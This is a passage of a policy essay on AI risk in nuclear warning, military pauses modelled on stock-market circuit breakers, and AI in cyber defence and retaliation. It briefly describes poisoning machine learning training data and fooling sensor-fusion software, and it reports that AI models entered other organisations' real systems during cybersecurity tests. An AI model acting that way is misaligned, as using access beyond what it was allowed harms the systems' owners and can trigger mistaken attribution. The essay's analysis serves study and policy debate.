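Officers can doubt an alert only if they have something to compare it with. In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (September 2026), Shanahan warned of "epistemic capture", which he distinguished from automation bias and called "more insidious and potentially more dangerous". He argued that the most serious risk may come from AI that shapes "what commanders believe to be true", even if it has no authority over weapons.

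An officer with automation bias trusts the software's answer too much. Epistemic capture may be a deeper problem, because the software has also selected the evidence, comparisons and alternatives that the officer would use to test that answer. A sceptical officer could then question every item on the screen and still reach the wrong conclusion. On this reading, asking for more human judgement is not enough, because people also need information that has not passed through the same software.

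An incident earlier in 2026 shows how AI-generated intelligence can mislead a military. During the war with Iran, a report circulated among US forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that the military prepared to intercept the ship by force. Officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026).

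This case did not involve a missile warning, and the planners had more than a few minutes. But a similar report could affect a missile warning if software combined intelligence with sensor data, as both Long and DIU propose. If a false report of enemy preparations led the software to treat an attack as 1,000 times more likely, a single sensor alarm would produce a score of 50 per cent instead of the correct 0.1 per cent.

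A president who has read the same intelligence report could make the error worse by counting it twice. Assuming that the 50 per cent comes from the sensors alone, the president may multiply the odds by 1,000 again and conclude that an attack is 99.9 per cent certain. A safer display would show the sensor evidence and the intelligence separately.

Shanahan had earlier proposed that officials disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. If these assessments were labelled, an officer would know which ones to check again. Other analysts would need to keep the label when they quoted or summarised an assessment, or the president might receive the conclusion without it.

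### Deceiving the sensors

Besides faults that occur by chance, warning systems can make errors that an adversary causes on purpose. A government planning an attack would want its missiles to look harmless. A third party that wanted two rivals to fight might try to fake an attack, and an attacker might stage repeated false alarms until crews stopped trusting the warnings.

The 2025 workshop's background papers describe two ways to fool machine learning. An attacker can alter the input in ways that people would not notice but that change the program's answer, or tamper with the training data so that the program learns a hidden mistake. Shanahan adds that adversaries could use fake recordings of leaders, or disinformation written by language models, to manipulate the signs that analysts watch for before an attack.

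Deceiving an infrared satellite and a radar at the same time is difficult, because a decoy would have to give off heat like a rocket and reflect radio waves like a missile. A program that combines their data may be an easier target, since an attacker who corrupts it can falsify everything it reports. In November 1979, direct lines from some of the sensors helped officers recognize that the simulated attack was not real. Keeping such lines would preserve a check outside the AI system.

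Deception also changes how useful each design is. A required wait works well against a fake that the attacker must keep up as more sensors come into range. A program that can only cancel alarms cannot raise a false one, even if an attacker corrupts it. But an attacker launching real missiles can try to make them resemble the tracks that the program rejects. Calculations that assume independent errors no longer apply either, because a capable attacker will try to fool both programs at once.

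The Federation of American Scientists recommends testing nuclear-related AI against deliberate manipulation as well as ordinary false alarms, and testing the software together with the people who use it. It also recommends a new review before a tool bought for a supporting task is used for a riskier one. For example, a program that the Defense Innovation Unit bought to help missile defence crews would need new tests before nuclear warning crews relied on it.

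A government must also consider what its rivals believe about its system. Participants in the 2025 workshop feared that states would assume the worst about one another, for instance that a rival had connected its early-warning AI directly to its missiles. Announcing a required wait might ease such suspicions, though rivals would have little way to verify it. An attacker would also learn from the announcement how many extra minutes it could count on.

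## Trading halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges have used required waits for decades, although the idea is still untried in missile warning. When prices fall too far, an automatic "circuit breaker" stops trading for a set time. The exchanges' records show, second by second, what traders did before and after each halt.

Paul Scharre drew the best-known comparison with war. In Foreign Policy (2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which opposing automated weapons react to each other so quickly that people struggle to control the escalation. He named it after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, he said competition pushes militaries towards speed, because a rival that decides badly but faster may force others to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer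 Robots’* also cites trading algorithms as a warning about autonomous weapons. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania proposes circuit breakers for military AI.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Worries about European debt had already pushed prices down that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These are futures on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. According to the US regulators' final report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the program was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

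This rule created a feedback loop, because the program sold faster whenever other people traded more. Shortly before 2:45:28, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed 27,000 contracts around in 14 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The burst would have raised the program's selling target by nine per cent of that, or about 2,400 contracts, even if the fast traders were only passing the same contracts back and forth.

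By 2:45:28 buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. Many investors had placed stop-loss orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, so each sale could set off the next. The futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because the waiting orders would have pushed the price outside a six-point range. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trade could go through. An auction then set a new price.

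After the pause, the futures stopped falling and rose about 4 per cent in three minutes. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (2010), Duffy, then executive chairman of CME Group, which owns the exchange, credited the pause. His own timeline weakens that claim, because several firms had started buying again just before the pause began. The selling program kept running until 2:51. The pause probably helped by giving buyers time to arrive before the next wave of stop-loss orders, but we can't tell from a single event how far prices would have fallen without it.

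The pause applied only to futures, and many individual shares kept falling. More than 20,000 trades between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. were at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40, some as low as a penny. The New York Stock Exchange had its own way of slowing trade in a falling share, but other exchanges stayed open and orders moved there. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported disagreement over whether this made the falls worse or attracted buyers who softened them. Duffy thought it made them worse.

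The market-wide circuit breaker was never triggered. Its lowest threshold was a 10 per cent fall in the Dow Jones index, which dropped about 9 per cent. Under the rules of the time, even a 10 per cent fall would not have stopped trading after 2:30 p.m. Most prices had recovered by 3:08. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that in June the regulators approved a simultaneous five-minute halt on all US exchanges for shares that moved 10 per cent within five minutes.

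The Pennsylvania centre attributes the crash to interacting algorithms, but the findings of Kirilenko and colleagues, who had the records of every account trading E-mini contracts, suggest a more ordinary cause. The high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices fell. Together with the slower middlemen, they never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order for 75,000. The crash is therefore weak evidence that fast machines spiral out of control by themselves, but it is a good warning about rules that tie one side's activity to everyone else's. A drone force ordered to match the enemy's rate of fire could escalate in the same way if it mistook decoys for shots.

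### How US halts work now

Computers update the value of the S&P 500 every second, and exchanges compare it with the previous close. A fall of 7 per cent stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20 per cent at any time closes the market until the next day.

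No official has to approve a halt. *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), a guide by the law firm Sidley, cites the Securities Exchange Act, which lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, change or suspend exchange rules for up to ten business days in an emergency. The president can end such an order. The SEC can also close an exchange for up to 90 days if the president does not disapprove. Using these powers would probably take longer than a 15-minute halt lasts, so traders can treat the halt as certain.

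In 2020, CME still did not receive the automatic halt signal, so its staff stopped futures trading by hand when they heard the announcement on a conference call. That took about a minute, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in that time, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advisers from six financial firms.

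Since October 2020, futures have reopened five minutes before shares, so that share traders can see a new price before they have to act. Futures also have a separate two-minute pause outside US trading hours, which follows a move of more than 3.5 per cent within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Four halts in March 2020

As the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 crossed the 7 per cent threshold four times in eight trading days. It fell further after every halt.

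| Date | Trading stopped | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The halts are meant to give buyers time to appear, not to hold up the price, so further falls do not make them a failure. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market without doing harm. Price quotes became steadier after trading resumed, and every S&P 500 share was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after reopening and that the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest.

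Critics of circuit breakers fear a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect a halt, and so cause it. The exchanges saw no sign of this at 7 or 13 per cent, reasoning that the index fell past 7 per cent on all four days and never reached 13. This argument is weak, because a rush would happen before the threshold, and where prices settle afterwards is poor evidence about it. More direct evidence comes from WFE, the exchanges' global trade body, which found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts.

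The WFE is not a neutral judge of circuit breakers, because its members operate them. March 2020 was also a limited test, because traders had hours to watch the market approach the threshold on only one of the four days with halts, 18 March. The halt on 16 March began one second after the market opened, and the halts on the other two days began less than six minutes after the open.

### China's four-day experiment

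China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the main index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would close the market for the day. Trading first stopped at about 1:13 that afternoon, according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). When it resumed, prices plunged again and the market closed.

On 7 January the market closed less than half an hour after opening, and a 15-minute halt left investors less than 15 minutes to trade. BOFIT (2016), a Bank of Finland research institute, reported that shares in Shanghai ended the day 12 per cent below their New Year's Eve level. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening. Its spokesman denied that the circuit breaker was the main cause of the slump but said it had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock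 rout* (2016). Analysts told Fortune that the thresholds were too low and too close together.

The United States had made a similar mistake. On 27 October 1997 trading stopped for 30 minutes after a 4.5 per cent fall. It resumed at 3:06 p.m., and 24 minutes later the market hit a second threshold and closed for the day. SEC staff noted that the market had fallen as far as the first threshold on 11 earlier days since 1945. Officials and exchanges came to believe that the narrow gap between the thresholds and the threat of closure might have added to the selling.

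| Market | First halt | Second threshold | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 4.5%, 30 minutes | 7.2%, closed for the day | 2.7 points |
| China, 2016 | 5%, 15 minutes | 7%, closed for the day | 2 points |
| United States, since 2012 | 7%, 15 minutes | 13%, 15 minutes | 6 points |
| South Korea, 2026 | 8%, 20 minutes | 15%, 20 minutes | 7 points |

A little algebra shows why the length of the closure matters. Let *h* be the chance that trading stops before an investor who waits can sell, *L* the loss from being unable to sell, and *B* the gain from waiting if the market stays open. Selling immediately is better when

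*h* × *L* > (1 − *h*) × *B*.

Suppose that *B* is 0.5 per cent of the investment. If a 15-minute halt would cost 0.1 per cent, the investor should sell early only when the chance of a halt, *h*, is above 83 per cent. If a closure until the next day would cost 3 per cent, a chance above about 14 per cent is enough. Every early sale also pushes the price closer to the threshold, which raises *h* for everyone else.

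Researchers disagree about whether this happened in China. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) found that the halts delayed the market's search for a new price and increased volatility, and it discusses a magnet effect near the thresholds. Other work on the same days found no magnet effect. China also limits how far each share can move in a day, and *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading calmed near those limits, though it describes earlier research as conflicting. A known threshold can therefore cause a rush, but doesn't always. The risk seems greatest when a small price move would trigger a long closure.

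A halt also can't remove a real reason to sell. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that South Korea halted trading on 28 July 2026, after restricting automated program trading. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports an eighth halt of the year the next day, as investors sold chip shares because they doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off. A twenty-minute halt gave them little reason to change their minds. In the flash crash, by contrast, a five-second pause may have been enough because nothing had happened to make American companies worth so much less. By the same logic, a pause between military forces could stop an escalation that began with a software error but would do little to stop a government that had decided to attack.

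### Exchanges and rival states

A US halt works because many exchanges follow one rulebook, use the same index and clock, and answer to regulators who can punish them. Two rival states have no such authority above them, and no public number like the S&P 500 that both accept as the trigger. Each side conceals its losses and may dispute who fired first. Even with these advantages, the American exchanges took about a minute to stop futures trading in 2020, which would be a long time in a flash war.

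Exchanges can also undo mistakes, as they did when they cancelled thousands of trades after the flash crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be reversed. A trading halt stops every participant at once, whereas a military pause would not stop a missile already in flight. A pause would also let both sides reload and reposition, which would carry some of the dangers of a re-alerting race. The side that had just attacked successfully would gain most from a freeze and might trigger one on purpose.

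The comparison is more useful within a single military, which has one operator and one set of rules. A commander could program drones to stop and request instructions after an unexpected burst of firing, and would not need the enemy's agreement to do so. But the enemy's drones would keep fighting, much as orders moved to other exchanges when New York slowed down. A pause in automated cyber response would have the same problem. A one-sided pause is safest where losing a few seconds would do little harm, for example in a patrol that can retreat.

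Exchanges have also had practice. The industry tests the market-wide halt four times a year, and regulators have repeatedly changed the thresholds that trigger it since 1988. Some firms were unsure of the procedures at the first halt of March 2020, and shares reopened fastest after the fourth that month. Rival states could rehearse a shared pause and the telephone calls that go with it, but they could hardly learn from repeated wars the way exchanges have learned from repeated halts.

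A pause that everyone knows about in advance can make people act faster before it starts. Suppose two governments agree that their autonomous forces will stop for a day after either side loses ten drones. A commander who has lost nine has a reason to use every remaining weapon before the next loss. A pause of a few minutes would create less pressure, because the commander could soon resume. Keeping the trigger secret or varying it at random would remove the visible deadline, but then a government could not check whether its rival was obeying the rule.

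## AI in cyber defence and retaliation

After a cyberattack, defenders may have only seconds to protect their own machines, but months to decide whom to punish. AI can greatly speed up detection (noticing the intruder) and containment (stopping the damage, usually by cutting infected machines off from the rest of the network). It helps less with attribution, or working out who was responsible, because the evidence may be on other people's computers or in another government's files. Response covers whatever a government then does, from a public accusation to a counter-attack.

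### NotPetya, from the first minute to the eighth month

On 27 June 2017, malicious software later named NotPetya began destroying data in Ukraine and then around the world. The attackers had broken into the Ukrainian company behind M.E.Doc, a tax and accounting program, and hidden their code in its updates. The Columbia University case study *NotPetya* (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021) reports that about 80 per cent of Ukrainian businesses used the program. Inside a network, NotPetya spread through a flaw in Windows. It also took passwords from the memory of infected computers, which let it reach machines whose owners had fixed the flaw.

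The best public figures on how fast the NotPetya malware spread come from the New Jersey Appellate Division's ruling in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), a lawsuit between the drug company Merck and its insurers. Steinberg and colleagues describe how Maersk, a Danish shipping company, recovered from the attack.

| Time taken | What happened |
|---|---|
| 90 seconds | NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines |
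| 5 minutes | It had infected about 20,000, of an eventual total above 40,000 |
| About 2 hours | Maersk's staff disconnected the company's global network |
| 10 days | Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs |
| Nearly 2 months | Maersk recovered fully |
| 233 days | Britain and the United States publicly blamed Russia |

In the first 90 seconds, NotPetya infected about 110 of Merck's machines per second. At that rate, it would have infected another 3,300 while an analyst took 30 seconds to approve an isolation order. After five minutes, even a perfect response could have saved only about half of the machines it eventually reached.

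Barriers inside Maersk's network would have helped more against NotPetya than a faster decision, because they work before anyone has noticed the attack. Maersk's IT staff had planned and budgeted for a security redesign, but the company never carried it out, partly because executives' pay did not depend on it. NotPetya then wiped nearly all of the roughly 150 servers that controlled access to Maersk's systems. One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken its office offline.

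Identifying the attacker was much harder, and anyone who had to name a culprit that afternoon could have made a case for several wrong ones. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, so it looked like the work of criminals, and some victims paid. It used EternalBlue, a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and another tool by a French programmer. It also damaged Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft.

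On 15 February 2018 Britain blamed the Russian military for the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, and the White House did the same within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The US statement promised "international consequences", but an official would not say what they were, according to Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018). The US Treasury imposed sanctions a month later, and in October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers.

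Governments may have been privately confident well before February, since diplomacy also delays public accusations. In the Merck case, the insurers' consultants concluded "with high confidence" that the attackers had very likely worked for Russia. Merck and the insurers still disputed this, but both had money at stake because the policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action" by a government. The court ruled for Merck without deciding who was responsible.

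### Which actions can wait

Under the earlier formula for missile warnings, acting at once is better than waiting when the probability of being right is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *L*). Here *F* is the harm from a mistaken action and *L* is the extra loss from waiting.

If disconnecting an office computer by mistake loses an hour's work, and leaving an infected one connected loses 1,000 hours, the defender should disconnect a computer when the chance that it is infected is above 0.1 per cent. If attacking the wrong country would do 1,000 times as much harm as taking another week to attack the right one, the government should wait until it is more than 99.9 per cent sure it has the right country. These ratios are illustrative, but they show why a single rule on speed cannot cover both decisions.

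Acting on a third party's servers falls between defence and retaliation. Attackers often route their traffic through hijacked computers, which may belong to a university or hospital in an uninvolved country. Disabling such a computer may stop the attack, but it also harms the owner and may break that country's law.

| Action | Whose network | Can it be undone? | Cost of waiting | Suitable confirmation step |
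|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate an office computer | One's own | Yes, by reconnecting it | Very high if malware is spreading | None beforehand; an analyst reviews it afterwards |
| Block traffic from a suspicious address | One's own | Yes | High | None beforehand; the block expires unless an analyst renews it |
| Shut down a port or hospital system | One's own | Usually, but the lost service may do lasting harm | High | The operator on duty decides, using a prepared plan |
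| Ask a host to take a server offline | A third party's | Usually | Moderate | The host checks its own logs |
| Disable a server without the owner's consent | A third party's | Only partly, if data or services are lost | High only if the server is directing a live attack | Legal review, and evidence that disabling it would stop the attack |
| Publicly accuse a government | Nobody's | Hardly | Usually low | Independent sources agree |
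| Counter-attack a state | The opponent's | Often not | Usually low | Independent sources agree, and a political leader approves |

An attacker who knows that a hospital automatically disconnects its systems at the first sign of malware can fake the signs and make the hospital disrupt its own services. Software should therefore isolate small parts of a network by itself but leave the decision to disconnect essential services to an operator. The operator needs authority to act within minutes, because an attacker can also exploit a long wait for approval.

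### When waiting could cost more

During an attack, a government may want to disable the servers behind it. That would have done little against NotPetya, which copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions. Disabling a server makes more sense when the attacker is directing the intrusion step by step. Even then, victims can often cut the connection at their own end, which is quicker and harms nobody else.

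A government may also fear losing its chance to respond, for example if its hackers have secret access to an opponent's network through a software flaw that the opponent could fix any day. AI may shorten the time such access lasts. Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said in November that AI was enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports Horne as saying that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than 1,000 flaws in a month.

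Suppose the government is 80 per cent sure who attacked it. It expects to be certain in a month, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it will have lost its access by then. Let *B* be the benefit of striking the right target and *F* the harm of striking the wrong one. Striking now is worth 0.8*B* − 0.2*F* on average. Waiting, and then striking only if the evidence confirms the suspicion, is worth half of 0.8*B*, or 0.4*B*. Waiting is therefore better when *F* is more than twice *B*.

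Mistakenly attacking a nuclear-armed state would surely meet that condition, while knocking a suspected criminal's server offline might not. A government can also reduce the pressure by keeping several ways into a network, much as survivable forces reduce the pressure to fire missiles. Sanctions and criminal charges do not depend on secret access.

Delaying a response is harder when an attack targets nuclear command systems. Some satellites and communication links serve both nuclear and conventional forces. James Acton, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in 2018 that an attack on these shared systems, meant only to help win a conventional war, could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Spying can look the same, because an intruder who can read a network may also be able to disable it. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the United States listed attacks on nuclear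 command and warning systems among the non-nuclear attacks that might lead it to consider nuclear use.

*L* could be large here, because a president who waits may lose the ability to send any order. But a counter-attack would not restore the link. The urgent step is to switch to backup systems, which gives leaders time to find out what went wrong.

An apparent cyberattack may be an equipment failure. In October 2010, launch crews in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for nearly an hour. Bruce Blair later wrote that the failure had raised the question of whether a hacker had cut the links, but that the cause was a badly installed circuit card. Software that automatically retaliated against the most likely enemy could have started an international crisis over a maintenance error.

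A government that retaliates against an opponent's shared systems creates the same uncertainty for the opponent. Shared systems are therefore poor targets for any quick response, even one a leader has approved in advance.

### The American approval process, and why Trump removed it

In 2012 President Barack Obama signed PPD-20, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, a secret directive that drew similar lines between defending a network and attacking someone else's. Agencies could defend their own networks under existing rules. Operations that affected other networks required coordination with other departments and, with some exceptions, the consent of the country where the effects would occur. Officials had to make "all reasonable efforts" to identify the adversary and the owners of the targeted computers.

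Any operation reasonably likely to have "significant consequences" needed the president's specific approval. The directive defined these as deaths, significant damage to property, serious harm to the economy or foreign policy, or significant action against the United States in response.

PPD-20 also had an emergency exception that let the defence secretary, or another agency head with the right authority, act against an imminent or ongoing attack if there was no time to get the president's approval. The attack had to threaten lives or lasting national damage, and network defence or law enforcement had to be too slow or too weak to stop it. The action had to be nonlethal in intent and effect, as limited as possible, and unlikely to have significant consequences. Those consequences included retaliation, so an agency could not use the exception for a counter-attack likely to provoke a serious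 response.

PPD-20 slowed operations because many offices had to examine them. The delay was a by-product of this confirmation step, as the directive set no minimum wait. Critics said the process held up operations unnecessarily, while supporters valued it as a way to think through possible repercussions, according to WorkScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*.

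In August 2018 President Donald Trump sided with critics of PPD-20, rescinding it and signing a classified replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). The new memorandum let the military skip a lengthy approval process for operations below the "use of force", or below a level that would cause death, destruction or significant economic harm. That description comes from unnamed officials in a Washington Post report, quoted in PJ Media's *White House Authorizes “Offensive Operations” As Part of New Cyber Security Strategy* (2018).

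John Bolton, then the national security adviser, gave deterrence as a reason. He wanted adversaries to learn that attacking the United States would bring worse consequences than they were willing to accept, according to the South China Morning Post's *White House authorises ‘offensive cyber operations’ to deter foreign adversaries*. Deterrence is the best argument for removing the delay. If hackers attack every week and approval takes months, a response may arrive too late for them to connect it with their attack. A lengthy review also makes little sense for a small operation whose effects are easy to reverse.

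Joshua Geltzer, a former National Security Council official, sympathised with giving agencies more power but said it "can't be at the expense of considering the various equities at stake" (New America, *PPD-20 elimination opens arguments over how U.S. should conduct offensive hacking operations*, 2018). Borghard and Lonergan, by contrast, thought fears of escalation might be "overblown" (*What Do the Trump Administration’s Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, 2018).

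A White House official later said that the new process was much quicker and had brought "operational success", WorkScoop reported. The public cannot check this, because the government has not disclosed which operations it carried out or rejected, or what mistakes it made. The speed of approval also doesn't measure the quality of the decisions. The Biden administration began reviewing NSPM-13, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*.

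In a memorandum on 12 August 2026, Trump extended offensive cyber operations to private companies. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that vetted American cybersecurity firms will be able to spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups, but only with written government approval for each operation. The firms must post a $1 million bond and warn the government if they come to believe that an operation may kill someone or amount to an armed attack. The memorandum also tells officials to use automation to streamline the programme. This could shorten the paperwork without weakening the approval check, but the same approvers might also have to handle many more requests.

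Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, reports that the programme excludes state-directed hackers as targets. To apply that limit, officials must establish that a group is not working for a government, which is often the slowest part of an investigation. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, reports warnings about escalation and mistaken attribution.

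### Plans to strike back automatically

In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, told *Wired* about an NSA programme called MonsterMind. He said it would detect the start of a foreign cyberattack, block it and possibly retaliate without human involvement. He objected that an automatic counter-attack might hit hijacked computers in an innocent country. Snowden's account is the main public evidence for the programme, but it does not establish that the counter-attack feature ever went into service.

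Software only has to recognise hostile traffic to block it, but retaliating also requires establishing who sent the traffic and what a counter-attack would damage. A design that combines the two tasks retaliates as quickly as it blocks, even though retaliation is the harder task.

More recent plans are clearer about automating defence. US Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" a full Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Such agents could isolate machines as fast as malware spreads. The Pentagon also wants AI to play a larger part in its wider cyber strategy. In September, officials previewed a plan that emphasised both AI and offensive operations, DiMolfetta reports in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026). An agent built to defend a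 network would need only wider permissions to act beyond it, though the plan's emphasis on AI and offence does not mean that officials intended to automate retaliation.

Defenders also have less freedom to automate than attackers. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, senior technologist David Chismon quotes a maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political. An attacker's agent can try something and move on if it fails, but a defender's agent may need the finance department's consent before it shuts down the payroll server. Organisations can settle many such questions in advance by agreeing which machines software is allowed to disconnect and for how long.

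### When the intruder is an AI model

On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Attackers were combining software designed to test defences with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. According to the NCSC, AI made attackers faster and more persistent, but they were not exploiting new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This strengthens the case for fast containment and routine repairs but not for fast retaliation, because waiting to strike back did not make the attacks the NCSC described harder to survive.

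AI may also make attackers harder to identify. Investigators look for distinctive tools and habits, but criminals and spies who use the same software and open model will leave similar traces.

Some intrusions may have no hostile intent. During 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged that their AI models had entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. If a model had entered a foreign ministry's network this way, the ministry's analysts would have seen a skilled intruder that demanded no ransom and whose traffic led back to an American company. They could reasonably have suspected American espionage.

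The August memorandum makes that suspicion more plausible, because the US government now openly plans to hire private companies for offensive operations. The programme targets only criminal groups, but a foreign government might doubt that the United States would keep to this limit.

The testing company's logs would have shown that the incident was a testing error, but the victim could not see them. A government that isolated the affected machines and asked the company or Washington for an explanation would have lost little by waiting. If it had retaliated immediately, it would have been responding to a mistake, and American officials might have taken the retaliation for an unprovoked attack.

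These incidents could also give real attackers an excuse. A government caught hacking a rival could claim a test had gone wrong. Investigators would need to compare the company's test records with the victim's evidence before accepting that claim. AI companies could help by keeping tamper-proof logs and providing a contact that foreign security teams can reach at any hour.

### Too many alerts

How well human analysts can check alerts depends on how many they must read. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, which found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67 per cent of them, and judged 83 per cent to be false. Vectra AI sells software for sorting alerts, so it benefits from showing that there are too many.

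By these figures, an alert arrives every 19 seconds, and about 760 a day are real. A team that checked a random third of the alerts would miss about 510 of the real ones. Analysts instead learn which kinds of alert are usually harmless and skip those. This saves time, but an attacker who knows which alerts analysts ignore can try to set off only those.

Conklin and colleagues consider the problem on a US submarine, where a sailor would monitor almost 1,000 connected devices alongside the weapons systems. An alert about a real break-in might appear in the same list as one about an outdated printer. Some alerts never clear because the fault came with the equipment or needs repairs ashore. The sailor is busiest when the submarine is at shallow depth and manoeuvring often among many other vessels, which is also when an intrusion would do the most damage.

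One proposal is software that estimates a submarine sailor's workload from the submarine's own data, such as its depth and the number of nearby vessels. When the sailor is busy, the software would handle minor alerts itself and pass on only the most serious. It would become more sensitive whenever outside communications were open. It would also keep every hidden alert for later inspection and regularly make the sailor review a sample, which should reduce automation bias.

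Nobody has yet shown that this design helps sailors catch more intrusions. Conklin and colleagues also warn that an attacker may be able to influence the number of alerts. If software hid more alerts whenever the total rose, an attacker could flood the screen with trivial ones and then break in.

AI can write a justification for each alert, but this gives analysts more to read, and the justification may not reflect how the model reached its answer. A long-term study of a working security centre, cited by Conklin and colleagues, recommended that AI show analysts evidence instead of telling them what to decide. That would suit attribution particularly well, because analysts have time to examine the evidence.

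### Forged evidence and known waits

Attackers can plant evidence against someone else. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Parts of its code pointed to North Korea, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that someone had forged one of the clues. In 2020, the United States charged the same group of Russian officers over this attack and NotPetya, which it and Britain had blamed on Russia in February 2018.

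An AI system trained to recognise hackers by their code could blame the wrong group within seconds, and with high confidence. Asking a second system to examine the same code would add little, just as a second missile alarm adds little if it uses the same data as the first. Better confirmation would come from a different kind of source, such as payment records or an informant. The matching British and American statements on NotPetya may have relied partly on shared intelligence, so outsiders should not count them as two separate findings.

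A delay that attackers know about is most dangerous when it applies to containment. If a company isolates machines only after a manager approves, attackers can strike at night or on a public holiday, when approval is likely to take longer.

Delaying a counter-attack helps the attacker much less than delaying defence, because the damage to the victim is already done. The attacker could use the time to erase logs or abandon servers, so investigators should copy evidence immediately, even if leaders will not need it for months. An attacker might also hope the victim will lose interest. A government can counter that hope by following through on punishment even when it is late, as the United States did when it brought charges in 2020 over NotPetya, more than three years after the attack.

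A third party that wants two rivals to fight would benefit from a quick counter-attack, because its forged evidence would only have to fool investigators until the order went out.

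## Promises to keep humans in control

Governments have mostly responded to fears of automated war by promising that people will stay in control. No treaty contains such a promise for nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements by seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. The differences in their wording matter to a leader who has a few minutes to judge a warning.

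### The wording since 2022

In a joint paper submitted to the NPT conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the promise covers "informing" a decision, it applies to the warning centre and the briefing as well as the launch order.

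When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had now made the promise jointly with its main rival, but the promise was narrower than before. It covered only the decision itself, so software could prepare all the information the leader had when making it.

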